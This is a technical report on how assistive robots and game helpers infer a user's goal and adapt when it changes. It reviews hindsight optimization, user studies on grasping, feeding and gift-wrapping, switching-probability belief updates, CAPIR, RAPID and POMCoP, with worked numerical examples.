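The robot must now use its belief to choose an action. The exact POMDP solution would be the policy with the lowest expected cost, accounting for everything the user might do next and how each command would change the belief. Solvers for continuous actions exist, but *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017) reports that they take several seconds to choose one action, while the robot makes 50 decisions per second and so has 20 milliseconds for each.

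Hindsight optimization, which Fern and colleagues also used, gets there by exchanging two operations:

$$V^*(b)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim b}\big[V_g^{\pi}(x)\big]\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad V^{HS}(b)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim b}\Big[\min_{\pi}V_g^{\pi}(x)\Big]$$

On the left, one policy has to serve every goal, because the robot cannot tell the goals apart. On the right, each goal gets its own best policy, as if someone will reveal the goal at the next step. Tailored policies can only be cheaper, so $V^{HS}$ is never higher than the true cost. The robot then picks its action by the same belief-weighted average as Fern and colleagues' assistant, with costs in place of rewards:

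$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

For three objects, this means three known-goal problems and a weighted sum. It involves no search through possible future beliefs.

Each $Q_g$ still depends on what the user will do later, so computing it could require long simulations. Javdani and colleagues considered simulating the user's noisy behaviour, or assuming that she always gives her most likely command. In the experiments, they instead assumed that she stops steering and the robot finishes alone. This assumption is plainly false, but it lets them write the cost in closed form and prevents errors in the user model from distorting the plan. The robot then moves in the direction in which the expected cost falls fastest, rather than searching for the best action.

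With the hand-written cost function, that direction has a simple form. If the robot moves at constant speed, the cost of reaching an object rises in a straight line with distance beyond $\delta$, so each distant object pulls on the hand with a strength equal to its probability:

$$\text{pull}\;\propto\;\sum_g b(g)\,n_g$$

where $n_g$ is the unit vector from the hand towards object $g$. If the hand is exactly between the cup and the bottle, equal probabilities cancel and the robot does nothing. At 0.75 to 0.25, it pulls towards the cup at half strength. If the objects are instead 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead, the forward part of the pull is 87 per cent of full strength whatever the belief, and only the sideways part depends on it. So the strength of the help depends on how far the goals agree about the next movement, and the robot can help a lot while it has no idea which object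 the user wants. Within $\delta$ of an object the pull weakens, which leaves the user room to adjust the grasp.

### Why the robot never tries to find out

As in the kitchen, hindsight optimization assigns no value to an action that helps only by revealing the goal. If the cup stands directly behind the bottle, for example, the user's forward command fits both, and hindsight optimization moves the hand forward. A method that accounted for the value of information might instead shift the hand sideways, so that the user's next command had to favour one of them.

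Javdani and colleagues see this as mostly an advantage. To gather information deliberately, the robot would move the hand to wherever the user's commands for different goals differ most, which may be somewhere the user does not want it to go, and earlier research suggests that people dislike machines that keep querying them. They also argue, as Fern and colleagues did, that users reveal their goals anyway, because once the best actions for different goals differ, so do the user's commands, and the robot can update its belief about the goal.

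The argument relies on users giving commands constantly and on those commands being able to distinguish between goals, but neither is guaranteed. Some users in the studies let the robot move by itself for long stretches. The studies suggest that this is a mild problem, since these users did intervene once the robot had brought the hand near all the objects. Commands can also be limited by the joystick. If it controls two dimensions at a time, a user in the mode for turning the wrist can't show that she wants to go left until she switches modes.

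*Recognition, prediction, and planning for assisted teleoperation of freeform tasks* (2013), by Kris Hauser, describes an earlier system that assists the user under a distribution of goals. A statistical model predicts both the type of task, such as reaching or grasping, and its details, such as the destination. According to Javdani and colleagues, the system plans a path with the lowest expected cost under the current distribution, follows it for a while, then updates the distribution and plans again. While planning, it assumes that no further information will arrive. Hindsight optimization makes the opposite assumption, but neither method gives actions credit for gathering information.

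Hauser also needs the cost to be a squared distance so that the computation splits up by goal, whereas Javdani and colleagues allow any cost for which they can compute $V_g$. The choice of cost affects the robot's behaviour because expected squared distance is lowest at the average of the goals' positions, weighted by the belief. With a belief of 0.9 in the cup and 0.1 in a bottle 40 cm away, that average is 4 cm from the cup, whereas expected unsquared distance is lowest at the cup itself.

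### Grasping: faster, but not better liked

The first study compared the POMDP method with blending, using the same goal predictor for both. Ten people with experience in robotics, but not with this system, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. They steered the arm with two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height.

The POMDP method was significantly faster (p = 0.006) and needed significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). Participants did not prefer it, although the researchers had expected them to for these reasons. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the POMDP method), the average was 2.9. This leans toward blending, but with ten participants it is not significantly different from the neutral 4. Participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One of them found the POMDP method quicker after some practice but disliked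 the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

In the recordings, some people who liked the POMDP method let the robot control most of the movement and made only small corrections. One never gave a forward command in any of the three trials, because the robot was already moving towards all the objects. People who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements. In one such case, the robot was heading for the right object but in a way the user did not like, so better goal inference would not have removed the conflict.

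Both patterns also violate the user model's assumption that people steer as if they had no help. Javdani's thesis later covers learning how users respond to assistance, which falls under the topic of users who adapt to the robot.

### Feeding: when confidence comes too late

The second study used a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, with a fork in its hand. Users had to line up the fork above one of three bites of food on a plate, and the robot then speared the bite and served it automatically. They controlled the arm with a two-dimensional joystick and a button that switched between three control modes. The study had 23 able-bodied participants aged 19 to 59, but the researchers excluded one for not understanding the instructions. Each participant was to complete five trials with each of four methods: unassisted control, blending, the POMDP method and full autonomy, in which the robot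 picked a bite itself.

On average, blending assisted for only 31 per cent of the time and took 29.4 seconds to first reach the confidence threshold at which it begins to help. Users of the POMDP method finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average.

This delay mattered because the hard part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, comes first and takes several mode switches. All three bites need the same turn, so the POMDP method could start on it at once. The blending system had to wait for evidence about which bite the user wanted, and by the time it had that evidence she had turned the fork herself. One participant complained that "most of the hard work was done by me".

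The POMDP method was significantly faster than blending and unassisted control, and it required fewer mode switches and less joystick input (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with it. Its success rate was also higher than that of unassisted control (p = 0.021) and blending, though the difference from blending was only just significant (p = 0.0498). Blending reduced joystick input compared with unassisted control, but was not significantly better in time, success or mode switches.

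This time people preferred the POMDP method to blending in both ratings (p = 0.012) and rankings (p = 0.006), although they still felt less in control. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average participants ranked unassisted control above both autonomy and blending, though the differences were not significant. One participant said the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

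The 31 per cent figure comes from one version of predict-then-act on one task. The baseline used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence, so a larger threshold distance would have made it help sooner but risked helping with the wrong bite. A system that measured confidence by the belief itself might also have started helping at a different time. The more general finding is that a robot that waits for one clear goal misses chances to give help that would serve every goal. How much help it misses depends on the task. In the grasping study, the hand needed little rotation before it got near an object, and blending did much better there.

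Neither study tested a goal change. In the grasping study, users picked up the objects one at a time, and each trial ended when the hand closed. In the feeding study, users said aloud which bite they wanted before they began to steer, except under full autonomy. The robot did not use the answer, but the researchers used it to check whether users got the right bite. Saying it aloud also committed users to one bite.

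### A change of target is not a change of goal

Javdani and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's goal is fixed but that the way she achieves it can vary. In one of their illustrations, the goal is to grasp a ball and the targets are 16 grasp poses. They prove two rules for combining targets when movements are deterministic.

For assistance, the cost of a goal is the cost of its cheapest target:

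$$V_g(x)=\min_{\kappa}V_\kappa(x)$$

Here $\kappa$ runs over the targets of $g$. This rule also needs a deterministic model of the user, and the assumption that she stops steering provides one. For prediction, the soft minimum replaces the minimum in both $V$ and $Q$, so a command counts in favour of the cup if it suits any good way of grasping it. Suppose reaching the handle and reaching the rim each have a total cost of 4, and the user's next command keeps the total for the rim at 4 but raises the total for the handle to 5. The command would score 1 if the rim were the only target and 0.37 if the handle were. The score for the cup is the average, 0.68.

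The score depends only on the current pose and command, so earlier commands toward the handle affect it only through the hand's current position. If the user heads for the handle and then switches to the rim, the belief over goals needs no correction. If the designer had listed "cup by the handle" and "cup by the rim" as two goals, evidence from the new commands would have to outweigh the evidence from all the earlier ones. The model can therefore allow for a change without a switching probability, provided that the designer put both alternatives under one goal.

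The drawback is that the robot no longer tracks which alternative the user wants and instead assists with whichever target has the lowest cost from the present pose. If the hand is closer to the handle, the robot pulls towards the handle, even if the user has been trying to reach the rim for several seconds. She has to push the hand to where the rim has the lower cost before the robot helps her reach it. This is a small nuisance for two grasps on one cup, but it would be a serious one if the designer tried to make the robot tolerant of goal changes by treating the cup and the bottle as two targets of a single goal, "get something to drink".

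The user's target can also be missing from the robot's list of goals. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrong. When users tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such conflicts and help less. A correction can be hard for the robot to distinguish from the start of a goal change, since in both cases the user steers away from the goal the robot has inferred.

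### Gift-wrapping: a user who moves on to the next box

The third study is the only one in which the user's goal changes within a trial. It first appeared in a 2016 conference paper by Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, and the 2017 paper reports it again. A person and a two-armed robot called HERB sit on opposite sides of a table with four boxes. The person ties a ribbon round each box and the robot stamps each one, in any order, but they can't both work on the same box at once.

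The robot now has its own arm and its own goals, and it needs to know the user's goal in order to stay out of the way. For each box the user might be working on, the cost to the robot is that of the cheapest box still open to it:

$$V_g(x)=\min_{g^r\ \text{allowed with}\ g}V_{g^r}(x)$$

where $g^r$ is a box the robot still has to stamp. Weighted by the belief, this sends the robot towards boxes that are close and that the user is probably not using. If the user's hand moves towards the two boxes on the left, the robot can start on one of the others before it knows which of the two she will take.

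Pellegrinelli and colleagues infer the user's goal from the path of her hand. This kind of predictor causes a feedback loop in shared control, but not here, because the robot doesn't move her hand.

The study compared three methods. In the fixed method, the robot stamped the boxes in a random order and ignored the person. In the predict-then-act method, it waited until one box had a 50 per cent probability of being the person's goal, then chose a different box and stamped it without watching the person any further. In the POMDP method, it continually updated its belief about the person's goal and adjusted its motion. The analysis included 26 of the 28 participants.

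| Method | Robot's time | Total time | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| POMDP | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

A "collision" means that the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. This never happened with the POMDP method, but with predict-then-act the hands were that close 0.44 per cent of the time, a small but significant difference. People also stood idle for less time with the POMDP method than with the fixed method (0.46 seconds compared with 1.62).

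The POMDP method was slower, though. The conference paper reports no significant difference in total time between it and predict-then-act, while the journal version reports a significant one (p = 0.032) with the same averages. The papers name different corrections for multiple comparisons, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Some of the slowness comes from the implementation, because the other two methods used a more refined motion planner. Participants' ratings depended on whether a collision had occurred, not on the method.

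A person who ties four ribbons moves to a new box at least three times. Javdani and colleagues handle this by rerunning the fixed-goal method, with achieved goals removed from both the user's set and the robot's set, until the robot has stamped every box. The conference paper mentions removing them only from the robot's set. Neither description includes a switching probability or a rule for resetting the belief when the user moves on.

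The details matter because the user and the robot finish at different times. If she completes the first box while the robot is halfway to the third, her goal changes during a run of a method that assumes it can't. Removing the finished box shifts the belief to the others but doesn't settle how to divide it among them. Suppose the belief was 0.91 for the finished box and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. Rescaling gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, but these numbers come from how her hand moved toward the first box and may be little help in predicting where she will go next. A reset would give each remaining box a third. The papers don't specify which of these the program did, or what point it treated as the start of the new path.

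Both papers nevertheless describe the robot as replanning smoothly when the person's goal changed, and the absence of collisions partly supports this. The POMDP robot could respond because it kept updating its belief and never committed to a box. The predict-then-act robot stopped observing the person once it had chosen a box, so it could not react. A predict-then-act robot that rechecked the person's goal during each movement would have been a harder test of the POMDP method.

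The study also didn't measure how long the robot took to recognise a new goal, or report whether anyone left a box unfinished. Finishing a box is the easiest kind of change to handle, because the completed work is visible and removes one goal from the list. If a user drops the ribbon halfway and reaches for another box, the old box stays on the list and the robot still counts all the evidence for it. Computing a new action 50 times a second doesn't help the robot recognise the change until the user's new movements outweigh the old ones.

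## Updating the belief when the goal can change

An assistant that assumes a fixed goal recognises a change only once the new evidence outweighs all the old. Suppose the user's goal is either a cup or a bottle, both equally likely at the start, and at each step she pushes the stick towards one of them. She pushes towards her actual goal three times out of four, so each push towards the cup multiplies the odds of the cup by 3, and each push towards the bottle divides them by 3. After ten pushes towards the cup, the odds are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. If her goal then changes to the bottle, the assistant needs at least eleven more steps to consider the bottle more likely.

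She then changes her mind and pushes towards the bottle. Her first push lowers the odds in favour of the cup to 19,683 to 1, her tenth makes them even, and her eleventh makes the bottle more likely. Until the odds are even, the robot works against her. When the hand is midway between the two objects, Javdani and colleagues' robot pulls towards the cup with a strength equal to the difference between the two probabilities. After eight pushes towards the bottle, the belief in the cup is still 0.9, so the robot still pulls at 80 per cent of full strength. If she had first steered towards the cup for a hundred steps, she would need 101 pushes to make the bottle more likely.

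Treating each push as weaker evidence doesn't help the belief recover sooner. If a push changed the odds by a factor of 2, the odds against the bottle would reach only 1,024 to 1 after ten steps, but the bottle would still need eleven pushes to take the lead, because each push toward it would also count for less.

Now suppose the assistant assumes a switching probability of 5 per cent per step. Before accounting for each new push, it moves 5 per cent of each goal's probability to the other goal. The odds for the cup now level off near 38 to 1 instead of growing without limit, because from there the transfer lowers them to about 12.7 to 1 and the next push towards the cup only restores them. When the user changes her mind, three pushes towards the bottle take the odds for the cup to about 4.2, 1.2 and 0.4, so the bottle leads at the third push instead of the eleventh.

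The drawback is that one wrong push now moves the belief much further. With the fixed goal, a wrong push after ten correct ones lowers the belief that the user wants the cup from 0.99998 to 0.99995. With the switching probability, it lowers that belief from 0.97 to 0.81, and the robot's pull from midway drops from 95 to 62 per cent of full strength. The user then needs about five correct pushes to restore the belief to nearly its earlier level. Two wrong pushes in a row leave almost no pull, and three produce a false alarm. A user who pushes the wrong way one time in four has a 1 in 64 chance of getting any given three pushes all wrong.

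This response is correct if the user really does change goals on 5 per cent of steps. When the odds are 38 to 1 against the bottle, a push towards it raises the probability that she now wants it to about 19 per cent, and the assistant should act on that. It overreacts only if she changes goals less often than it assumes, or pushes the wrong way by mistake more often.

### The update in two steps

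The calculation puts back the sum that dropped out of Bayes' rule when the goal was fixed. The assistant first applies the goal transitions,

$$\bar b(g')=\sum_g P(g'\mid g)\,b(g)$$

and then weighs the new command $u$ by how well each goal explains it:

$$b'(g')\propto P(u\mid s,g')\,\bar b(g')$$

Here $P(g'\mid g)$ is the probability that a user whose goal was $g$ now has goal $g'$.

The transitions also let the assistant reconsider goals it has ruled out, because the switching probability gives every goal a small share of the belief at each step. Under the fixed-goal rule, a goal with zero probability stays at zero. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes this failure in agents that cooperate with unfamiliar teammates: if a teammate switches to a type of behaviour with a very low or zero probability, the agent may recognise it slowly or not at all.

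### CAPIR and the dog that helps to catch ghosts

*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) used this update for helper characters in computer games. It built on Fern and Tadepalli's framework but explicitly dropped the assumption of a fixed goal. In its test game, the player is a shepherd who has to shoot three ghosts in a maze, and the program controls a dog that rounds them up. The shepherd can hurt a ghost only from within three steps, but ghosts usually run away from anyone within four, so the shepherd and dog have to work together to cut off a ghost's escape.

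Planning for the whole game would take too much computation. A level with $m$ free cells and $n$ ghosts has about $m^{n+2}$ states, or over 300 million for 50 cells and three ghosts. CAPIR therefore treats each ghost as a separate subtask with 125,000 states and solves it as an MDP before the game begins. During the game it only has to infer which ghost the player is chasing, and this target must change at least twice in a level with three ghosts.

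The belief update has the two steps above, with subtasks as goals. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a player who, at each time step, has an 80 per cent chance of continuing with the current ghost and a 20 per cent chance of moving to another. The designer can make some switches more likely than others or build in a required order for catching the ghosts, and the player may return to a ghost she abandoned. The user model is the noisily rational one, except that it scores each of the player's moves by its value if the dog responds with its best move. The dog then chooses its move by hindsight optimization. Jain and Argall later built a filter with transitions between goals for assistive robot arms.

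Twenty graduate students played five levels twice each, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert player from the research team controlling it. The order was random, and the students didn't know who controlled the dog. After each level, they said in which of the two playthroughs the dog had been more useful.

On the first three levels, players rated CAPIR's dog as better than the expert's or indistinguishable from it more than half the time, and they finished about as fast with either. On the fifth and largest level, they rated CAPIR's dog as better less than a third of the time, but as better or indistinguishable more than half the time. Games on that level took 4.3 per cent longer on average with CAPIR.

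CAPIR did worse on the fourth level, where one route through the maze looks like an approach to any of the three ghosts. CAPIR always started with equal probabilities for all three. When players took that route, the dog needed several turns to work out which ghost they wanted, and the human expert was quicker. When players took another route, CAPIR helped efficiently. A switching probability would not fix this, because changing the weights of old and new moves can't separate the ghosts when every move fits all three equally well.

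Nguyen and colleagues tested how helpful the dog was overall. They didn't record when players changed ghosts or how soon the dog detected the change, and they didn't compare CAPIR with a version that assumed a fixed subtask. The good ratings show that an assistant whose model includes goal transitions can be nearly as useful as a skilled person in a small game, but we don't know how much of that is due to the transitions.

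### Choosing the switching probability

If a user switches goals with a constant probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, they keep a goal for $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. A probability of 5 per cent gives an average of 20 steps, and the 20 per cent in CAPIR's illustration gives five. A designer can therefore set $\varepsilon$ by estimating how long people usually pursue one goal.

The table shows how the choice affects the example with two goals and 3-to-1 evidence, assuming the user has pushed towards the cup long enough for the odds to level off.

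| Switching probability per step | Odds level off near | Bottle leads at contrary push | Chance of that many slips in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 to 1 | 1st | 1 in 4 |
| 5% | 38 to 1 | 3rd | 1 in 64 |
| 1% | 198 to 1 | 4th | 1 in 256 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 to 1 | 6th | 1 in 4,096 |

Lowering the assumed probability of a goal change from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes assumed changes fifty times rarer but only doubles the recognition delay, from three pushes to six. An estimate that is ten times too low therefore adds a push or two to the delay but protects much better against false alarms. Overestimating is more dangerous, because at 20 per cent every slip changes which goal the assistant infers. For a user who rarely changes her goal, a small nonzero value seems the safer guess.

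The probability of a goal change applies to one time step, so it has to change when the length of the step changes. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018), a paper on how an ideal observer tracks a hidden state that can change, fixes a rate per unit of time and multiplies it by the step length. If a user changes her goal every 10 seconds on average, the rate is 0.1 per second. An assistant that updates twice a second should use 5 per cent per step, while Javdani and colleagues' arm, which updates 50 times a second, would need 0.2 per cent. Using 5 per cent for the faster arm would mean assuming that she changes her goal every 0.4 seconds on average.

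That mistake would ruin the inference, because each step also provides less evidence at 50 steps per second. In the earlier made-up figures for that arm, a full-speed push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, at each step. With a switching probability of 5 per cent, the belief in the cup would never rise above 0.62, however long the user pushed. With 0.2 per cent, it would level off at about 0.96, and if the user then reversed the push, the bottle would become the more probable goal after about a second. If the belief assumed a fixed goal, ten seconds of pushing towards the cup would take ten seconds of reversed pushing to cancel.

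How confident the belief can become thus depends on both the switching probability and the strength of the evidence. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) shows more generally that the limit depends on the information gained in the average time between changes. *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) adds that the best rate of discounting depends on noise in the observer's senses. When the researchers accounted for that noise, the rats' discounting was close to optimal, and the rats adjusted how much past evidence they used when the task began to change faster or slower. An assistant with a well-chosen switching probability can therefore still work badly if its user model is poor. If the model treats each push as 3-to-1 evidence for a goal, but the user's hand is so unsteady that a push is worth only 1.5 to 1,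 three twitches will still change the inferred goal.

The assistant could also learn how often the goal changes. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) shows how an ideal observer can infer both the present state and how often it changes. This matters most when a single observation is too noisy to identify the state, as is usual with a joystick. But goal changes may be rare. If a user changes her mind twice in a session, the assistant has only two examples to learn from, and it has to infer even those from her commands. Recorded sessions in which users report their goals would give a more direct estimate, though it might not hold for other users.

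### What a constant probability leaves out

Users' goal changes are unevenly spread over time, and many happen when a subtask visibly ends, such as just after the user has put down a cup. A constant switching probability makes a change just as likely while the gripper is still closing around the cup, and as likely half a second after the last change as half a minute after.

The remedy is to let the transitions depend on the visible state, so that $P(g'\mid g)$ becomes $P(g'\mid g,s)$. While the hand is empty, the user might have a 1 per cent chance per step of switching her goal from the cup to the bottle. Once the cup is in front of her, that chance might rise to 80 per cent. The first step of the update would then make the bottle more likely than the cup, so the assistant would predict the change before she touched the joystick.

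A transition rule of this kind would also have determined what to do with the probability of a box the user has just finished, which the gift-wrapping study left open. In the earlier example, the finished box had a probability of 0.91 and the others had 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing the 0.91 equally among the other three gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, which are much closer to equal than the 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 produced by rescaling.

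The usual constant model also treats every other goal as equally likely to come next. CAPIR's transition table allows these probabilities to differ, but with eight goals, someone has to specify or estimate 56 of them. None of these versions lets the robot's action cause a goal change, so they don't fit a user who gives in to the robot.

### Capping and discounting

Designers can get a similar effect without a model of goal changes. They can cap the belief, so that no goal ever gets too far ahead, or discount old evidence, so that it counts for less at every step. The exact update does some of both, which is easier to see in logarithms. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the odds in favour of the cup after step $t$, and $\ell_t$ the contribution of the latest push, here $\log 3$ or $-\log 3$. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* gives the two-goal update as

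$$y_t=\ell_t+\log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{y_{t-1}}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\,e^{y_{t-1}}+(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If the old belief is weak, the second term is roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)\,y_{t-1}$, so a switching probability of 5 per cent removes about a tenth of the old evidence at each step. If the old belief is strong, the term approaches its upper limit of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so at the same switching probability the old evidence never contributes odds of more than 19 to 1. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* identifies the same two regimes and reports that people's decisions in two tasks were consistent with them. That finding is about how people track a changing signal, not how often they change their own goals.

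The table compares the methods in the two-goal example. The cap limits the odds to 19 to 1. The discount keeps 70 per cent of the old log-odds at each step, a value chosen so that the odds level off at about the same point as with the switching probability. The last column shows how much effect a single push towards the cup, made at even odds, still has after five steps without evidence.

| Method | Odds after ten pushes to the cup | After one contrary push | Bottle leads at | One push, five empty steps later |
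|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 59,049 | 19,683 | 11th push | 3.0 |
| 5% switching probability | 38 | 4.2 | 3rd push | 1.8 |
| Cap at 19 to 1 | 19 | 6.3 | 3rd push | 3.0 |
| 30% discount per step | 35 | 4.0 | 2nd push | 1.2 |

With the cap, the robot recognises the change as quickly as it does with the switching probability, and it recovers faster from a slip because one correct push returns the odds to 19 to 1. A discount severe enough to limit strong beliefs also erases weak ones, which is a problem because a joystick often provides only weak evidence.

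Steps without user input matter because some of Javdani and colleagues' participants let the robot move on its own for long periods. If the user takes her hand off the stick because the robot is going the right way, a constant switching probability makes the belief drift back towards even odds. At 0.2 per cent per step and 50 steps a second, the cup's lead over the bottle halves in about three and a half seconds, so the help fades while she is relying on it. A cap avoids this, but it also preserves an old belief through a long pause in which the user may well have changed her mind. To treat her lack of input as a sign of approval, the assistant would need a user model that includes that assumption.

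If the transition probabilities and the user model are right, the exact update is by definition the best of these methods, and it takes little more computation. For $k$ goals, CAPIR's transition step takes about $k^2$ operations, which is trivial for a handful of objects on a table. The main reason to use a shortcut is that the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates*, a summary of Trevor Sarratt's thesis, makes this argument for agents that meet a teammate for the first time, since exact inference would need known or learned transition probabilities.

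### Sarratt's beliefs about inconsistent teammates

Sarratt and Jhala (2015), in *RAPID*, tested such a shortcut. After each Bayesian update they mix the result $\hat b_t$ with the uniform belief $b_0$ from the start of the game:

$$b_t=w\,b_0+(1-w)\,\hat b_t$$

With $k$ goals, no probability can fall below $w/k$ or rise above $w/k+1-w$, so an unlikely goal can become the most probable one after a few observations. The survey of ad hoc teamwork describes this idea as letting the belief decay towards the prior, and also discusses methods that explicitly try to detect when a change happens.

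The method comes from online learning, but it is the switching model in another form. It spreads a share $w$ of the belief evenly over all the goals, as an exact observer would if the user picked her goal again at random with probability $w$ after each step. So the designer still has to choose $w$, which acts as a switching probability. Sarratt and Jhala chose their value by experiment, and the weight on the starting belief is printed as 0.85. With two goals, that weight would keep the belief in each goal between 0.425 and 0.575, and a single action pointing to the less likely goal would make it the more likely one. If 0.85 was meant as the weight on the updated belief, the range would be 0.075 to 0.925.

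The test game was Cops and Robbers, in which two cops have to reach the same robber's cell at the same time. The teammate was always simulated. It moved towards its target with 10 per cent noise. One version never changed its target, another changed it once, on the eighth turn, and a third changed it at random, more often when the target was far away compared with the other robbers. Each pairing played 100 games in each of five mazes with ordinary Bayesian updates, then did the same with the mixed belief.

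The mixed belief significantly shortened the recognition delay in six of the ten combinations of a maze and a teammate that changed targets, and made no significant difference in the other four. In the best case, the delay fell from 5.0 actions to 1.0. The result was clearer for the teammate that changed targets at random, with a shorter delay in four of the five mazes. So a constant weight was useful even though the true switching probability varied with distance.

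The agent with the mixed belief also identified the right target more often in eight of the fifteen combinations, counting those with the teammate that never changed, and less often in four. In one maze it recognised changes sooner (after 6.1 actions instead of 8.9) but was right on only 36 per cent of steps, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary update. Sarratt and Jhala attribute such cases to noise in the teammate's behaviour and suggest tuning the weight. They study tuning under noisy observations in *Tuning Belief Revision for Coordination with Inconsistent Teammates* (2015), again in a simple game. Human players, whose inconsistency motivates this work, are likely to be noisier than a program that follows the shortest path nine times out of ten.

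Better beliefs usually meant faster captures. The pair needed significantly fewer steps in nine of the fifteen combinations and significantly more in one. Another exception was a maze with one-way doors, where a wrong move can trap a player. When the teammate changed targets once, the pair averaged 51 steps with the mixed belief and 38 with the ordinary update, a difference right at the researchers' threshold for significance. An agent told the true target at every turn needed 50 steps in the same maze, so poor recognition can't be the whole explanation. Sarratt and Jhala suggest that this agent sometimes committed too early because it knew the current target but didn't know that the target would change.

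## Choosing how to help when the goal may change again

An assistant can allow for goal changes in its belief but ignore them when it plans, as CAPIR, the program that controls the ghost-chasing dog, does. At every step, CAPIR's belief update moves some probability from each ghost to the others. CAPIR then picks the dog's move as if the player will keep chasing her current ghost until she catches it.

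### Values that assume the goal will last

Nguyen and colleagues choose the dog's action by hindsight optimization, which weights the values $Q_g(s,a)$ by the belief $b(g)$. The program computes each $Q_g$ before the game begins, from an MDP that contains only one ghost:

$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[R_g(s,a,s')+\gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

The same $g$ appears on both sides, so $V_g(s')$ is the value of the next state if the goal stays $g$ from then on. The switching probability affects the weights $b(g)$ but not the values they multiply.

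A planner that allows for change has to average over the next goal as well as the next state:

$$Q(s,g,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\Big[R_g(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{g'}P(g'\mid g,s')\,V(s',g')\Big]$$

with $V(s,g)=\max_a Q(s,g,a)$. If the goal cannot change, the inner sum has one term and this is CAPIR's equation again. If it can, a state gains value from being a good starting point for the goals that the user might adopt next.

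The extra sum can require much more computation. CAPIR is fast because each subtask includes only one ghost. The value of switching to another ghost depends on where that ghost is, so the program would have to track all three at once, which would bring back the 300 million states it was designed to avoid. *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013), a thesis on computer-controlled helpers in games, makes the same compromise for the same reason. The belief update assumes that the player keeps her target with a probability of 90 per cent per step, while the values assume that she always keeps it. The sum takes less computation when the goals are a cup and a bottle that stay still on a table, because the visible state is the same for both goals. The planner then solves one problem with twice as many states instead of two separate problems.

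### A fork in the path

The following example is original to this report. A robot arm can take three paths, and the user currently wants the cup. One path leads directly to the cup and another directly to the bottle, each in 3 steps. The third path reaches either object in 4 steps and splits only after the third step. After each step that doesn't reach an object, the user switches to the other object with probability $h$. She switches at most once, and the assistant sees the change immediately.

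If she switches after the first step on the direct path, the arm has to go back one step and then take 3 steps to the bottle, which makes 5 in all. If she switches after the second step, the total is 7. If she doesn't switch, it is 3. The average is

$$5h+7h(1-h)+3(1-h)^2=3+6h-4h^2$$

The shared path always takes 4 steps, because both objects are one step away where it divides, so it is the better choice once $h$ exceeds about 19 per cent.

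A planner that uses CAPIR's rule compares 3 steps on the direct path with 4 on the shared path, and takes the direct path whatever $h$ is. Carrying the belief one step forward before planning would help only a little. The planner would then calculate that the direct path takes 3 steps with probability $1-h$ and 5 with probability $h$, an average of $3+2h$, so it would not choose the shared path until $h$ reached 50 per cent.

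Still, 19 per cent per step is a high rate. If each step takes a second, the user changes her mind about every five seconds. At 5 per cent the direct path takes 3.29 steps on average, so a planner that ignores goal changes still picks the right path. But if leaving a direct path takes 10 extra steps, perhaps because the arm has to put something down first, the threshold falls from 19 per cent to about 4, and the same planner picks the wrong path at 5 per cent. A designer deciding whether the planner needs goal transitions should therefore consider how many extra steps it takes to back out of an action, as well as how often users change their minds.

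The assistant in this example knows the user's current goal, so it would gain nothing by asking her about it. The shared path can still be worth taking in case her goal changes later.

### Simulating futures with POMCoP

In the fork example, the assistant sees each goal change immediately. Real assistants have to infer these changes, and a planner that takes this into account has to consider how its actions will affect its later beliefs. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) describes such a planner for helpers in cooperative games, and Macindoe's thesis develops the approach in detail. The main test is again Cops and Robbers, mostly on maps with one-way doors. The helper doesn't know which robber the player is after. It can ask her, but asking takes one of its turns and answering takes one of hers.

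The helper chooses each move by simulating many possible futures, 50,000 of them on the ordinary maps. Each simulation starts with a goal for the player, drawn at random according to the helper's belief. If the helper gives a probability of 0.7 to the player wanting the red robber, about 70 per cent of the simulations start with that goal. The simulated player then moves according to the user model and may change her goal along the way. The robbers respond and the helper moves again, until someone catches a robber or the game reaches 100 steps. The search tries promising moves more often, but it also returns to moves it has rarely tried. The helper then makes the move with the best average result. After the real player responds, the helper keeps the simulated cases that match what it observed, and these form its new belief.

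In each simulated future, the helper's moves can depend only on what it has done and observed so far, not on the goal drawn for that future. Asking a question therefore has value, because the answer differs between futures and the helper can take a different route after each answer. Hindsight optimization would give the question no value.

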